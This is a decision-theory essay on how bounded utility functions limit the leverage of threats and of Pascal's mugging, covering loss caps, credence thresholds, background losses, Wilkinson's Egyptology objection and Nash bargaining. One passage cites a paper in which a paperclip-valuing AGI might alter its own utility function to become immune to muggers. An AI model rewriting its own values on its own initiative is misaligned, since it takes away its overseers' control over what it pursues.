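The most common utility functions in economics, those with constant relative risk aversion, can't be bounded at both ends. If relative risk aversion is below 1, utility has a lower bound at zero wealth but no upper bound. If it is above 1, utility has an upper bound but falls to minus infinity as wealth approaches zero. At 1, utility is logarithmic and has neither bound.

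Levy works out what these functions imply when nobody can have less than one cent or more than $1,000 trillion, roughly all the wealth in the world. Someone with relative risk aversion below 0.75 would turn down a certain $10 million for a 1% chance of owning everything and a 99% chance of having $1. Someone above 1.15 would rather have $1 for certain than an even chance of one cent or all the wealth in the world. Levy doesn't discuss extortion, but a threat could create the second choice. If this person owned everything and faced an even chance of being reduced to one cent, they would pay all but $1 to avoid it.

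Levy concludes that people's relative risk aversion must be close to 1. The argument relies on introspection about choices that nobody could test with real money, and on the limits to how much money exists. A threatener who can do other kinds of harm doesn't face those limits.

Whether a proposal counts as a threat or an offer depends on what the victim expects if they refuse. For example, Bob with capped gains would pay at most $211 for a one-in-ten chance of an extra $1 million. But suppose he is already due to inherit $1 million and Alice threatens to block it. If he gives her threat a credence of 0.1, he would pay all of his $10,000 to protect the inheritance. With the inheritance on its way, losing $10,000 barely matters to him, but losing the inheritance would return him to a level of wealth at which money matters much more.

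## Compare the cap with the threatener's reach and credibility

How much a cap on losses lowers leverage depends on how much harm the threatener can do and how likely the victim thinks that harm is.

### A cap on total losses

Suppose that a victim adds up all its losses in dollars, and that a total loss of h costs it

V(h) = M(1 − exp(−h/s))

units of utility. M is the ceiling, the most utility it can lose. The saturation scale, s, is the size of loss beyond which further losses add little. A loss of s uses up 63% of the ceiling, and a loss of 3s uses up 95%. The curve that cut Alice's leverage over Bob from $1,000 to $209 has this form, with an s of $2,000.

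Paying is also a loss, so meeting a demand of D costs the victim V(D). Refusing costs it p × V(h) on average. It pays when

M(1 − exp(−D/s)) ≤ pM(1 − exp(−h/s)).

M appears on both sides and cancels. Solving for the largest D gives

leverage = −s × ln(1 − p(1 − exp(−h/s))).

The ceiling M therefore has no effect on leverage. Cutting M from a million to one while keeping the saturation scale s the same only changes the units of utility. The formula still includes s because s is an amount of money, like the demand.

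Leverage depends on the saturation scale s, which is roughly how many dollars the victim has to lose before the curve bends. This is easy to miss when the formula uses one number for both s and the cap M. Suppose a designer wants small losses to count as they did before the cap, so that losing the first dollar still lowers utility by about one unit. Then M has to equal s, and the formula becomes M(1 − exp(−h/M)). Lowering M now reduces leverage, but only because it also lowers s.

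The table shows the most a victim would pay if s is $1,000 and its credence is 0.1.

| Threatened harm | Leverage without the cap | Leverage with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1 | $1 |
| $100 | $10 | $9.56 |
| $1,000 | $100 | $65 |
| $10,000 | $1,000 | $105 |
| $100,000 | $10,000 | $105 |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $105 |

The cap reduces the leverage of a threat a tenth the size of s by less than 5%, and that of a threat the size of s by about a third. Beyond ten times s, extra harm adds almost no leverage. Raising the threat from $10,000 to $1 billion gains the threatener half a cent.

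So a cap matters only if the threatener can do harm near or beyond the saturation scale s, or can make the victim believe it can. Alice can't take more than Bob's $10,000. If his saturation scale were $1 million, she could still get about $996 from him at a credence of 0.1, compared with $1,000 if he had no cap.

### Credible threats

However large the harm, leverage under this cap never exceeds −s × ln(1 − p), where s is again $1,000. This limit rises steeply with the credence p.

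| Credence | Threat of $5,000, no cap | Threat of $5,000, with the cap | Largest possible threat, with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $50 | $10 | $10 |
| 0.1 | $500 | $105 | $105 |
| 0.5 | $2,500 | $686 | $693 |
| 0.9 | $4,500 | $2,244 | $2,303 |
| 0.99 | $4,950 | $4,094 | $4,605 |
| 1 | $5,000 | $5,000 | no limit |

If a threatener can do $5,000 of harm, bounding the victim's utility leaves the threatener with about a fifth of its leverage when the victim gives the threat a credence of 0.1, half at 0.9 and all of it at certainty. When a large threat is almost certain, its expected disutility is close to the cap, so the victim will make a payment whose disutility is also close to the cap.

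Without a cap, doubling the harm increases leverage as much as doubling the credence. With the cap, a threatener who can do $5,000 of harm and whose threat has a credence of 0.5 gains only $7 of leverage by doubling the harm, but about $220 by raising the credence to 0.6. Such a threatener would gain more from a hostage, a public commitment or a record of carrying out threats than from a bigger weapon.

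The threatener can also split the threat into smaller ones. The victim in the tables would pay $105 to stop a single threat of $100,000 at a credence of 0.1. For 1,000 threats of $100, it would pay $9.56 to stop each one, or about $9,560 in total. A cap on gains instead favours one large threat. Splitting works only if the threats are independent, so that the threatener might carry out some and not others. If the threatener would carry out all of them or none, the victim faces one threat of $100,000 and should pay no more than $105.

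### A cap on one good

The ceiling does matter when the cap covers the harm but not the payment. Suppose the victim's concern for some good, such as the safety of strangers, follows the same formula, while each dollar it pays costs it k units of utility with no cap. It pays when kD ≤ pM(1 − exp(−h/s)), so

leverage = (pM/k) × (1 − exp(−h/s)),

which is never more than pM/k.

M/k is the ceiling in dollars, the most the victim would pay to be certain of preventing the worst possible harm to that good. If M is 2,000 units and losing a dollar lowers utility by one unit, then leverage at a credence of 0.1 is at most $200. Halving M cuts this to $100. Halving k as well brings it back to $200, because halving both only changes the units.

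The ratio can also change without any redesign. Under logarithmic utility, k halves each time the victim's wealth doubles, so a richer victim will pay more dollars to protect the same capped good. The saturation scale matters less here than under a cap on total losses, because it determines how much harm the threatener has to threaten to get close to the limit, but not the limit itself.

The two kinds of cap give similar protection against doubtful threats but very different protection against credible ones. Suppose M/k is $1,000 for a single-good cap, s is $1,000 for a whole-utility cap, and the threatened harm can be arbitrarily large. At a credence of 0.1, the victim would pay at most $100 under the single-good cap and $105 under the whole-utility cap. These limits rise to $900 and $2,303 at a credence of 0.9, and to $990 and $4,605 at 0.99. The single-good cap also limits the victim's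 total payments to any number of threateners to M/k, provided the victim considers their threats together, because it would lose at most M by refusing them all.

### The credence below which every threat fails

The same formulas give the credence below which a victim will refuse a particular demand, no matter how much harm the threatener names. For a demand of D, that threshold is

1 − exp(−D/s) for a cap on total losses, and kD/M for a cap on one good.

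When the demand D is small compared with the saturation scale s, the first threshold is close to D/s. A victim with a scale of $1,000 refuses to pay $5 if it thinks the threat has less than about a one-in-200 chance of being real. With a scale of $1 million, the threshold is one in 200,000. The same thresholds apply to unlikely accidents, so a low cap also leads the victim to skip some precautions in ordinary choices.

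The credence threshold depends on the demand, so a threatener can lower it by asking for less. The victim with a scale of $1,000 would pay 5 cents at any credence above one in 20,000, if the harm were large enough. A cap never reduces leverage to zero while the victim gives the threat any credence.

### Pascal's mugging

These thresholds are most useful against threats that combine a tiny credence with an enormous harm. In the original version, from Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), the stranger who wants $5 claims magic powers from outside the Matrix and threatens to kill 3^^^^3 simulated people. In this notation for very large numbers, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, all 3s, about 7.6 trillion levels high. 3^^^^3 is much larger again.

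Yudkowsky's victim has good reason to doubt the story, but no ordinary degree of doubt is enough to offset the size of the threat. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by a probability written as a decimal point, as many zeros as the Bible has letters, and then a 1 would barely change it.

Yudkowsky asked whether an agent could reasonably have a credence small enough to compensate for the size of the threatened harm. He considered Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor. It gives each hypothesis a prior probability that halves with each extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. A program that describes 3^^^^3 deaths can be very short, because the prior depends on the program's length, not on the time or memory needed to run it. The harm can therefore grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky worried that an AI that calculated this way would let tiny differences between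 tiny probabilities override everything else, whereas a person would laugh at the stranger. He wrote that he had no satisfactory solution.

A cap stops the calculation from depending on the number of people threatened. Suppose a victim would pay $1 million to save one stranger, but its concern for strangers levels off at a billion lives' worth, so that M/k is 10^15 dollars. It would then give in to a $5 demand only if its credence in the threat were above 5 × 10^−15. If its credence is 10^−20, the threat's leverage is a thousandth of a cent, whether the mugger names 3^^^^3 people or 3^^^^^3. If its credence is 10^−12, it would pay up to $1,000, so it hands over the $5.

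*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes a version with an artificial general intelligence that values only paperclips. Somebody claims to control the universe and threatens to eradicate paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the machine hands over a few resources. According to the paper, a probability of 10^−12 would be enough to make the machine give in, and it might want to change its own utility function to become immune. If it could have made 1,000 paperclips with the resources, its saturation scale would have to be below the threshold of 10^15 paperclips to resist this mugger.

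*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story as a dialogue in which the mugger has forgotten his gun and makes an offer instead. Pascal has an unbounded utility function and values 2,000 happy days exactly twice as much as 1,000. The 10 livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him. He puts the chance that the mugger has magical powers and will keep any promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so the deal has an expected value of 100 happy days, and Pascal hands over his wallet.

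Pascal needed a cap on gains because the mugger made him an offer, not a threat. If he valued any extension of his life at no more than a billion happy years, the mugger's best offer would be worth about three seconds of happiness. The forum post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that a policy of refusing all threats wouldn't have helped him. It concludes that Yudkowsky's version is a problem about decisions, which such a policy solves, while Bostrom's is a problem about what to believe.

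### What refusing the mugger implies

A participant in the forum discussion *Why aren't bounded utilities the default assumption?* points out that the mugging still works if the bounds are wide enough, so one has to know where they are.

Some defenders of bounded utility have tried to derive the bound from a refusal to pay. Suppose there is nothing so bad that you would pay $5 to prevent a 10^−100 chance of it. Then for every harm, 10^−100 times its disutility is less than the disutility of losing $5. No harm can be more than 10^100 times as bad as losing $5, so your utility function has a floor. A similar argument about paying $5 for a 10^−100 chance of something wonderful shows that it has a ceiling. In general, the bound is roughly the reciprocal of the probability at which you would refuse, in units of what you refused to give up.

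The mathematics is right, but the premise is open to dispute. One opponent in the same debate replied that he would refuse a mugger because he thought the claim was much less likely than 10^−100, not because he would ignore a real 10^−100 chance of something sufficiently terrible. To separate the two explanations, the defender of the bound proposed a harm 10^750 times as bad as losing $5, with a prior probability of 10^−1000. The expected harm is negligible, so both sides refuse to pay. If evidence then raises the probability to 10^−500, the expected harm becomes 10^250 times as bad as losing $5. The opponent said that he would pay and saw nothing objectionable in that, since raising a probability by a factor of 10^500 takes a great deal of evidence. The defender said that nobody would really give up $5 over an event with a probability of 10^−500.

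Refusing a mugger implies bounded utility only for someone who would still refuse if the tiny probability were beyond dispute. Most people have never considered such a case, and their intuitions about probabilities like 10^−500 are weak evidence about their values.

Even if the argument succeeds, the bound it establishes gives little protection against other threats. Someone who would refuse to pay $5 at a probability of 10^−100, but would pay if the probability were slightly higher, has a bound equivalent to losing about 5 × 10^100 dollars. A threatener with a one-in-100 chance of doing $1 million of harm has $10,000 of leverage over this person, the same as if there were no bound. An argument by the philosopher Vann McGee, relayed in *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, has the same limitation. McGee showed that an agent with unbounded utility can accept an infinite series of bets, expecting to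 gain from each one, and be certain to lose overall. Any bound avoids this result, including one far too high to affect a real threat.

An agent that is unsure of its own bound can have an effective ceiling much higher than the one it thinks most likely. Suppose it is 99.9% confident that its ceiling for some harm is equivalent to $1,000 and gives a 0.1% chance to a ceiling of $1 trillion. If it averages over the two, its effective ceiling is about $1 billion. If it gives a mugger's threat a one-in-a-million chance of being real, the mugger would have $1,000 of leverage over it, compared with a tenth of a cent under the $1,000 ceiling. The average has to be finite for the agent's utility function to be bounded at all. A mugger may also exploit doubt about the background, meaning the good and bad that already exist.

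### Credences that fall as the stakes rise

The main alternative to a cap is to leave the utility function unchanged and have the victim assign lower credence to larger threats. Naming a larger harm then may not help the threatener. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* describes a version of this approach in which one's chance of being able to affect 10^n people is about 1 in 10^n, so the mugger gains nothing by naming more victims. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* likewise proposes a prior probability that shrinks in proportion to the size of the claim, which limits how much a mugger can take.

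How fast the credence falls is crucial. The table assumes that the victim's utility is linear and uncapped, with a credence of 0.1 in a $1,000 threat throughout.

| How credence changes with the harm, h | Leverage at $1,000 | At $100,000 | At $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | $100 | $10,000 | $100 million |
| Falls in proportion to 1/√h | $100 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Falls in proportion to 1/h | $100 | $100 | $100 |
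| Falls in proportion to 1/h² | $100 | $1 | a hundredth of a cent |

Exaggerating a threat increases leverage unless the victim's credence falls at least as fast as the threatened harm rises. If credence is inversely proportional to the square root of the harm, a victim is a thousand times as sceptical of a $1 billion threat as of a $1,000 threat, but would still pay a thousand times as much to avoid it. If credence falls faster than the harm rises, exaggeration reduces leverage, and the threatener's best threat is a moderate one.

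Peter Baumann (not the Tobias Baumann who proposed the three ratios for judging threats) replied to Bostrom along these lines in *Counting on numbers* (2009). He points out that Bostrom's Pascal reasons this way himself at first. Pascal gives the mugger perhaps one chance in 1,000 of returning ten times the value of the wallet and a much lower chance of returning 20,000 livres, and the mugger doesn't object. The mugger gets around this by asking how likely he is to keep any promise at all, and he names the promise only after Pascal has given a number.

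*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* objects to Baumann that a mugger with magical powers would use the same magic to deliver a small reward or a huge one, so the size of the reward should not affect the credence. A reader replied that even if you give a probability of 10^−30 to the claim that the mugger is magical and will deliver on any promise, you should think he will probably manage an easy card trick if he promises one. The reader concluded that the credence has to depend on the promise, and that Pascal should have revised his when he heard the figure. The author answered that this confuses doing the trick with doing it by magic, which remains as unlikely as before.

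The disagreement depends on whether the victim gives any credence to unlimited power. Let q be the probability that the mugger can do any amount of harm and will do it if refused. Then the credence in a threat of harm h never falls below q, however large h is, so leverage is at least q × h. As h increases, this grows without limit unless q is exactly zero. One participant therefore said that we should give zero probability to anyone's having the power to produce arbitrary amounts of utility. This is uncomfortable because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero, whatever the evidence.

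A less drastic proposal from the same discussion requires only that, for any given state of knowledge, an event's probability times its utility stay below some bound. For a victim with linear utility, that product is the threatener's leverage. A critic asked what the bound should be, since one worth 20 happy years would let a mugger take nearly everything the victim had, and with a lower one the victim might not bother to save for retirement. The proposer then suggested that the product should shrink towards zero as the stakes grow, which would let ordinary risks count in full. The 1/h² rule in the table satisfies this condition, but the 1/h rule does not.

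A reader of *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* described an agent with unbounded utility that meets the stronger condition. Each planet is worth one unit to the agent, and it assigns a probability of 1/2^n to the universe having exactly n planets. A threat to destroy ten planets can be real only if at least ten exist, which has a probability of 1/512, so the threat's leverage is at most 0.02 planets. For a hundred planets, the leverage is below 10^−27. Another reader objected that this requires a very strange prior, which penalises things for being big.

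Solomonoff's prior penalises only complexity, not the size of the stakes. The forum post *Comments on Pascal's Mugging* quotes a theorem that, for agents using priors of this type, the expected utility of every option is undefined if a computable utility function grows without bound. The victim then can't calculate the value of paying or of refusing, so it has no loss ratio to compare with its credence. An agent therefore needs either a bounded utility function or a prior that takes the stakes into account.

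Yudkowsky later described a problem with such a prior in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). Suppose a stranger offers to save 10^(10^100) lives for $5, and you assign a probability below 10^−(10^100) to the offer being genuine. Even if the stranger then snaps their fingers and conjures up a giant silhouette, you apparently have to keep believing that the offer is bogus. No experience would be strong enough evidence to overcome such a small prior, because there is always a much larger chance that you are hallucinating.

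*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* calls this approach dogmatism and considers it the most promising justification for refusing a mugger. It concedes that some long-shot gambles would remain attractive, and that evidence might undo a milder penalty. Evidence matters much less to an agent with a cap. Suppose a threatener claims it can do $1 billion of harm and produces enough evidence to raise the victim's credence to 0.9. A victim that had relied on scepticism alone would pay up to $900 million, while one with a saturation scale of $1,000 would pay at most $2,303.

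## Check how much has already been gained or lost

The calculations so far for caps on losses assume that the victim has lost nothing yet. Most victims have already lost something, and much of what they care about may have gone badly for reasons unrelated to the threat. A cap on total losses counts these earlier losses too, so part of the range up to the cap may be used up before the threatener demands anything.

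### Whether everything rescales

In another forum discussion of bounded utility, a participant imagined an immortal altruist who has helped quadrillions of people and whose utility is close to its upper bound. A mugger threatens to torture quintillions of people unless the altruist pays $5. Being so close to the bound makes the $5 matter less to the altruist than to anyone else, but the torture would lower the altruist's utility to levels where each loss matters more. The participant hoped that everything would rescale, so that paying would be as bad a deal for the altruist as for an agent with no such history.

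Another participant replied that an agent near a bound can make the same choices as it did far from it, because a change of units never affects decisions. For example, an agent that discounts the future exponentially has less and less utility still open to it, but its decisions follow the same pattern. The first participant then asked whether two agents with the same bounded function, one living in a hell and the other in a utopia, would start paying at the same credence. The reply was that the thresholds would probably differ.

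The difference can be enormous. Suppose both agents have the S-shaped function

u(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x/1000)),

where x is the total of everything good minus everything bad, valued in dollars. It is −10,000 in the hell and +10,000 in the utopia. A mugger demands $5 from each and threatens unlimited harm, which would take their utility to zero. The agent in the hell pays if its credence is at least one in 200. The agent in the utopia pays at one in 4.4 million, because its $5 comes from the flat top of the curve and the threat covers the whole drop.

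The participant who expected the thresholds to differ thought this hardly mattered, because most universes would be nowhere near a bound and one person's decision would almost never move a universe close to one. The rarity of such decisions is a reason to doubt muggers, whatever the victim's utility function. Most universes would be far from a bound only if the bounds were very wide, and wide bounds protect only against threats of astronomical harm.

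### Background losses under a cap on total losses

Let B be the losses that the victim suffers whatever it decides. Paying D takes its total losses from B to B + D, and the threatened harm takes them from B to B + h. The loss ratio is then

(V(B + D) − V(B)) / (V(B + h) − V(B)).

Under the exponential cap, V(h) = M(1 − exp(−h/s)), the background B multiplies the values of the payment and the harm by the same factor, exp(−B/s). The factor cancels when the two are compared, so the background only rescales the stakes and leaves the threatener's leverage unchanged. With a saturation scale of $1,000 and a background of $9,000, the payment and the harm each count for about an eight-thousandth of what they would without the background, and the victim still pays at most $105 at a credence of 0.1.

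It is wrong for the similar-looking cap V(h) = h/(h + s), which also rises from 0 towards a limit. The most that an unlimited threat can extract under this cap is

(B + s) × p / (1 − p).

The background adds to the saturation scale. At a credence of 0.1 and a scale of $1,000, a background of $9,000 raises the limit on leverage from $111 to $1,111. It affects small threats much less, raising the leverage of a $100 threat from $9.17 to $9.91, close to the $10 it would have with unbounded utility.

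The difference comes from the Arrow-Pratt coefficient, whose size is 1/s everywhere on the exponential curve, so every part of that curve has the same shape. On the second curve its size is 2/(h + s), which falls as losses mount. A victim with large background losses is therefore on a straighter part of the curve, and the threatener's leverage moves towards p × h.

Clipping has the opposite effect until the victim reaches the floor. If losses count in full up to $5,000 and not at all beyond that, an unlimited threat has a leverage of p × ($5,000 − B). Once the background reaches $5,000, neither the payment nor the harm matters to the victim, who would hand over everything under the convention that indifferent victims pay.

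### Background harm under a single-good cap

Now suppose the cap covers only harm to strangers, and each dollar the victim pays costs it k units of utility whatever has happened to strangers elsewhere. The background then reduces the threatened harm but not the payment, and leverage under the exponential cap is

(pM/k) × exp(−B/s) × (1 − exp(−h/s)).

The table gives the most that an unlimited threat can extract at a credence of 0.1. The saturation scale is $1,000 for the smooth caps, and M/k is $1,000 for the caps on one good.

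| Cap | B = 0 | B = $1,000 | B = $4,000 | B = $9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total losses, exponential | $105 | $105 | $105 | $105 |
| Total losses, h/(h + s) | $111 | $222 | $556 | $1,111 |
| Total losses, clipped at $5,000 | $500 | $400 | $100 | everything |
| One good, exponential | $100 | $37 | $1.83 | 1 cent |
| One good, h/(h + s) | $100 | $50 | $20 | $10 |

The same distinction applies to gains. One forum commenter worried that an AI with bounded utility might discover that the universe was much larger than expected but decide not to expand further because it already had 99.999% of achievable utility. That would follow if the downsides of expanding fell outside the capped total. If they fell inside it, they would shrink along with the benefits, and under an exponential cap the AI's decision would not change.

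### Leaving the background out

One possible fix is to ignore whatever the decision doesn't affect. The participant who asked about the immortal suggested the philosopher Mark Colyvan's relative expected value theory, which subtracts the utilities of two options in each possible case before averaging. Others pointed out that for a bounded function this always gives the same answer as ordinary expected utility. The utilities are capped before they are subtracted, so the background has already affected them.

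To keep background losses from affecting the decision, the bound would have to apply to each change separately, with the count of losses restarting at zero before each decision. This makes the victim inconsistent. Suppose it assigns a loss of h dollars a disutility of h/(h + 1000), and it knows that tomorrow it will lose $1,000 whatever it does and then face a threat of unlimited loss, to which it gives a credence of 0.1. Planning today, it would agree to pay up to $222, so a threatener could get $200 by asking now. Tomorrow, after the count restarts, it would pay at most $111, although it has learned nothing new.

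Only linear and exponential functions avoid this, because only they have an Arrow-Pratt coefficient that is the same everywhere. Linear functions have no bounds and exponential functions have a bound at only one end, so a function with bounds at both ends must be sensitive to the background somewhere. If the exponential function that caps losses also applies to gains, utility grows exponentially with gains. With a scale of $1,000, the victim would then pay $5 for a one-in-a-million chance of $8,520.

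### The Egyptology objection

Wilkinson (2020), in *In defence of fanaticism*, objects to bounded utility because of this sensitivity. Fanaticism is the view that, for any sure gain and any probability, however tiny, that probability of some large enough gain is better. A bounded utility function can avoid fanaticism, but Wilkinson thinks the consequences are worse than accepting it. He assumes totalism, on which an outcome's value is the sum of everything good and bad in all of history. If utility is a bounded function of that sum, the right choice between a safe option and a gamble today can depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt.

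The objection gets its name from an older argument against averageism, the view that an outcome is as good as the average life in it. An averageist deciding whether to have a child would need to know whether the child would raise the average, and so would need to study how well the ancient Egyptians lived. The argument doesn't apply to totalism unless the total is capped. Wilkinson's principle of Background Independence rules out this dependence on unaffected lives by requiring that adding the same value to every outcome of two lotteries never changes their ranking.

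Background Independence requires a mugger's leverage over a victim to be the same at every B. Of the caps in the table, only the exponential cap on total losses meets this requirement. Under the h/(h + s) cap on total losses, a mugger could get ten times as much from a victim who learned that suffering in ancient Egypt was equivalent to $9,000 of losses rather than zero.

Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, make the same complaint about "timid" theories, which hold that at some point no increase in a payoff can make up for a slightly lower chance of getting it. They argue that it would be implausible to call greatly improving the lives of the roughly one billion people in extreme poverty trivial just because wonderful things had happened in other galaxies and the world's value was already near its upper limit. They also argue that timid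 theories without a bound on value have a version of the same problem, so dropping the bound would not be enough to escape it.

The objection applies mainly to agents who put a cap on the good of the whole world, and it is much weaker for agents who care about their own money. Bob has good reason to treat a $1,000 demand differently when he is down to his last $1,000. Wilkinson accepts that a hundredth dollar or apple can reasonably matter less than the first, because dollars and apples are only means to other things. Beckstead and Thomas allow that their point may have less force for a person's own welfare.

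### Uncertainty about the background

An agent rarely knows the size of the background. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, represents it as a probability distribution and adds it to the payoff of every option. The distribution is independent of the agent's choice and of the resulting payoff. In effect, the agent averages its utility curve over all the points where it might be. If the curve bends within a few thousand dollars but the background might be anywhere within several million, the averaged curve bends only over a range of millions.

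With the S-shaped function from the hell and utopia example, a victim who knows that it is at the midpoint pays $5 to avert an unlimited harm if its credence in the threat is at least one in 400. Suppose instead that its uncertainty about the background follows a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails, and that there is an even chance that the total lies within $5 million of the midpoint. The victim then pays if its credence is at least one in 1.6 million, so the uncertainty removes nearly all of the protection even though the function is the same.

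Wilkinson uses a general version of this result. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some. In the case of threats, paying D stochastically dominates refusing if the background has a Cauchy distribution with a scale of at least D/p and the threatened harm is large enough. Any victim whose utility always increases with value must then pay, however tight the bounds on that utility. For a $5 demand and a credence of one in a million, a scale of $5 million is enough.

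Under the exponential cap on losses, by contrast, an uncertain background leaves leverage unchanged if it consists only of losses and is independent of the threat, because it multiplies the disutility of the payment and of the harm by the same average factor. If the background might also include gains with tails as heavy as the Cauchy distribution's, that average is infinite and the victim can't compare its options.

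Wilkinson also presents an Indology objection, in which an agent uncertain about the Indus Valley civilisation prefers a gamble that it knows it would reject whatever years of research revealed. This objection doesn't affect a victim who maximises the expectation of a bounded function, because if refusing is better for every possible finding, it is also better on average. The objection applies to other ways of resisting muggers, such as ignoring very small probabilities.

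### Whether the Egyptology argument proves too much

In the later paper *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson responds to an objection by the philosopher Jeffrey Russell. The original argument relied on the principle that adding the same option to each of two others never changes their ranking. Russell showed that this principle conflicts with fanaticism if one also accepts stochastic dominance.

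Suppose option H gives you a St. Petersburg game if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and option T does the reverse. H and T are equally good. Adding H to H gives you a game with doubled prizes on heads and nothing on tails, while adding H to T gives you an ordinary game however the coin lands. Both combinations have the same chances of winning $4, $8 and each larger prize. In the remaining half of cases, H plus H pays nothing and T plus H pays $2, so T plus H is better.

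Wilkinson's solution is to restrict the principle to added options that are independent of the choice, as events in ancient Egypt are. He argues that comparisons of options depend on the differences between outcomes, which stay the same when every outcome becomes better or worse by the same amount. He concedes that, together with stochastic dominance, the restricted principle implies almost all the verdicts of expected value theory. This rules out risk aversion and risk seeking about value, even at ordinary odds.

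A victim who accepted the argument would therefore give up more than its bound. It would also have to pay up to p × h to avert any harm, including one threatened by a mugger. Someone who finds that more absurd than a link between today's choices and ancient Egypt can reasonably reject the restricted principle instead, because the argument gives no independent reason to think the link is worse.

### Benya's mugging

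A mugger can also exploit a victim's doubts about its own past. In *Pascal's Mugging for bounded utility functions*, a forum post by Benya, the victim remembers living in a vast utopia for an immensely long time, so its utility is almost at the upper bound and extra years add almost nothing. The mugger says these memories are false and the victim has lived a much shorter life, then offers to extend its life enormously for $5.

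Suppose the victim's utility from y happy years is 1 − exp(−y/1000), it remembers 30,000 happy years, and it values $5 as much as one happy day. If it is sure of its memories, the promised extension and the lost day are each worth about a ten-trillionth of what they would be worth to a newborn. Because both shrink by the same factor, the victim still pays only if it thinks the mugger has at least a 1 in 365,000 chance of delivering.

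Suppose the victim gives one chance in a billion to its memories being false and, if they are false, one chance in ten to the mugger delivering the extension. The victim pays, even though its overall chance of getting the extension is only one in 10 billion. Almost nothing is at stake if its memories are true, so the decision depends on the case where they are false. The expected gain is more than 30,000 times the expected loss.

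The trick works even on an exponential function because the mugger's chance of delivering depends on whether the memories are true. If it didn't, the background would cancel and the threshold would stay at one in 365,000. A mugger who says he knows about the false memories creates this link, since finding out that he was right about them would make his other claims more believable.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a case without a mugger, *Lingering doubt*. The people of a utopia have good historical evidence that the past was also happy, but they can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible one. They can choose an option that modestly benefits everyone alive if the past was good, or one that benefits only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. With bounded value, the second option can be better, because benefits add little value to a world already near the limit. Both cases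 arise for any cap that flattens gains.

One participant in the forum discussion said that an immortal who doubts its memories has a problem with uncertainty, and that bounded utility is not to blame. This is only partly right, because an agent whose utility is linear in happy years values the next thousand equally whether or not its memories are true, so the mugger's story about the past would gain him nothing. The participant's remark that the immortal is far more likely to be hallucinating is more useful. The more ways the memories could be false without the mugger having any special power, the lower the chance that he will deliver if they are false. The victim can refuse once it puts that chance below one in 365,000.

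Threateners can use the same method. Under the exponential cap on one good, $9,000 of background harm cut the leverage of an unlimited threat from $100 to about a cent. If the threatener persuades the victim there is a 1% chance that none of that harm took place, leverage rises to $1.01. Under the h/(h + s) cap on total losses, the threatener would rather exaggerate the victim's past losses, because larger past losses raise its leverage.

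Under a single-good cap, doubt about the past can't raise leverage above pM/k, the limit when there is no background harm. It is safer to use that figure than to rely on background harm to lower it, since a threatener may be able to change what the victim believes about the past. The h/(h + s) cap on total losses sets no such limit, and leverage keeps growing with the losses the victim believes it has suffered.

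## From the most a victim would pay to what is extracted

Leverage is the most that Bob would pay, and Alice may have to settle for less. Pressing the button would cost her $500 and gain her nothing, so she too is better off with an agreement. A cap on Bob's utility can change the settlement, the amount they agree on, even when it leaves Alice's leverage unchanged.

### Nash's bargaining solution

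Economists usually start from the solution Nash proposed in *The Bargaining Problem*. It needs a set of possible agreements and a disagreement point, which is the outcome if the two parties fail to agree. The solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of their utility gains over the disagreement point.

Suppose Bob is certain that Alice will press the button if they don't agree. The disagreement point leaves Alice with $9,500 and Bob with nothing. If Bob pays D instead, Alice gains 500 + D and Bob gains 10,000 − D. With linear utility on both sides, the product

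(500 + D)(10,000 − D)

is largest when D is $4,750. Each of them is then $5,250 better off than if Alice had pressed the button. Alice has $10,000 of leverage but gets less than half of it.

With linear utility, when the threatened harm is certain, the settlement is half the difference between the harm to the victim and the cost to the threatener. If pressing the button cost Alice $5,000 and Bob $10,000, Bob would pay only $2,500. The break-even rule leaves out the threatener's costs, but in bargaining a dollar of cost to Alice lowers the payment as much as a dollar of harm to Bob raises it.

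The case for multiplying the gains is that only Nash's solution has four properties together, as Volij and Winter (2002) explain in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*. No other agreement is better for both parties, and parties in identical positions do equally well. Removing agreements they would not have chosen doesn't change the outcome, and neither does changing the units of either party's utility. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, also reached the solution by modeling the negotiation itself as a game.

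Bargaining by alternating offers gives nearly the same answer. The lecture slides *Behavioural Economics* cover a game in which two people take turns proposing how to divide a dollar, and each round of delay multiplies its value to them by δ. The first proposer gets 1/(1 + δ) of the dollar, which approaches a half as δ approaches 1. Alice and Bob have $10,500 of gains to divide. If Alice proposes first and δ is 0.9, she gets 53% of the gains and Bob pays $5,026.

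### When both parties choose their threats

All this assumes that Alice would press the button. If she would back down, both would keep their $10,000 without an agreement, and Bob would have no reason to pay.

Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to situations involving threats. Each party first chooses a threat, which it must carry out if they fail to agree. The two threats determine the disagreement point, and the parties then settle as before. A party may therefore commit itself to something it would never want to do, because the commitment improves its settlement.

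When both utilities are linear in money, each party does best by maximising its own wealth minus the other's at the disagreement point. In Baumann's variation, Bob has a button too. If he commits to pressing it in response to hers, the disagreement point leaves Alice with $7,500 and Bob $1,000 in debt, and the settlement falls from $4,750 to $4,250. Bob's button made him slightly more willing to pay under the break-even rule, but it helps him in bargaining because it hurts Alice more than it hurts him.

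### How the victim's utility function changes the settlement

Now give Bob the cap on gains from earlier, with utility 1 − exp(−x/2000), and keep Alice's utility linear. He is still certain that she will press the button, so the most he would pay is still $10,000. The settlement is the D that maximises

(500 + D)(1 − exp(−(10,000 − D)/2000)).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

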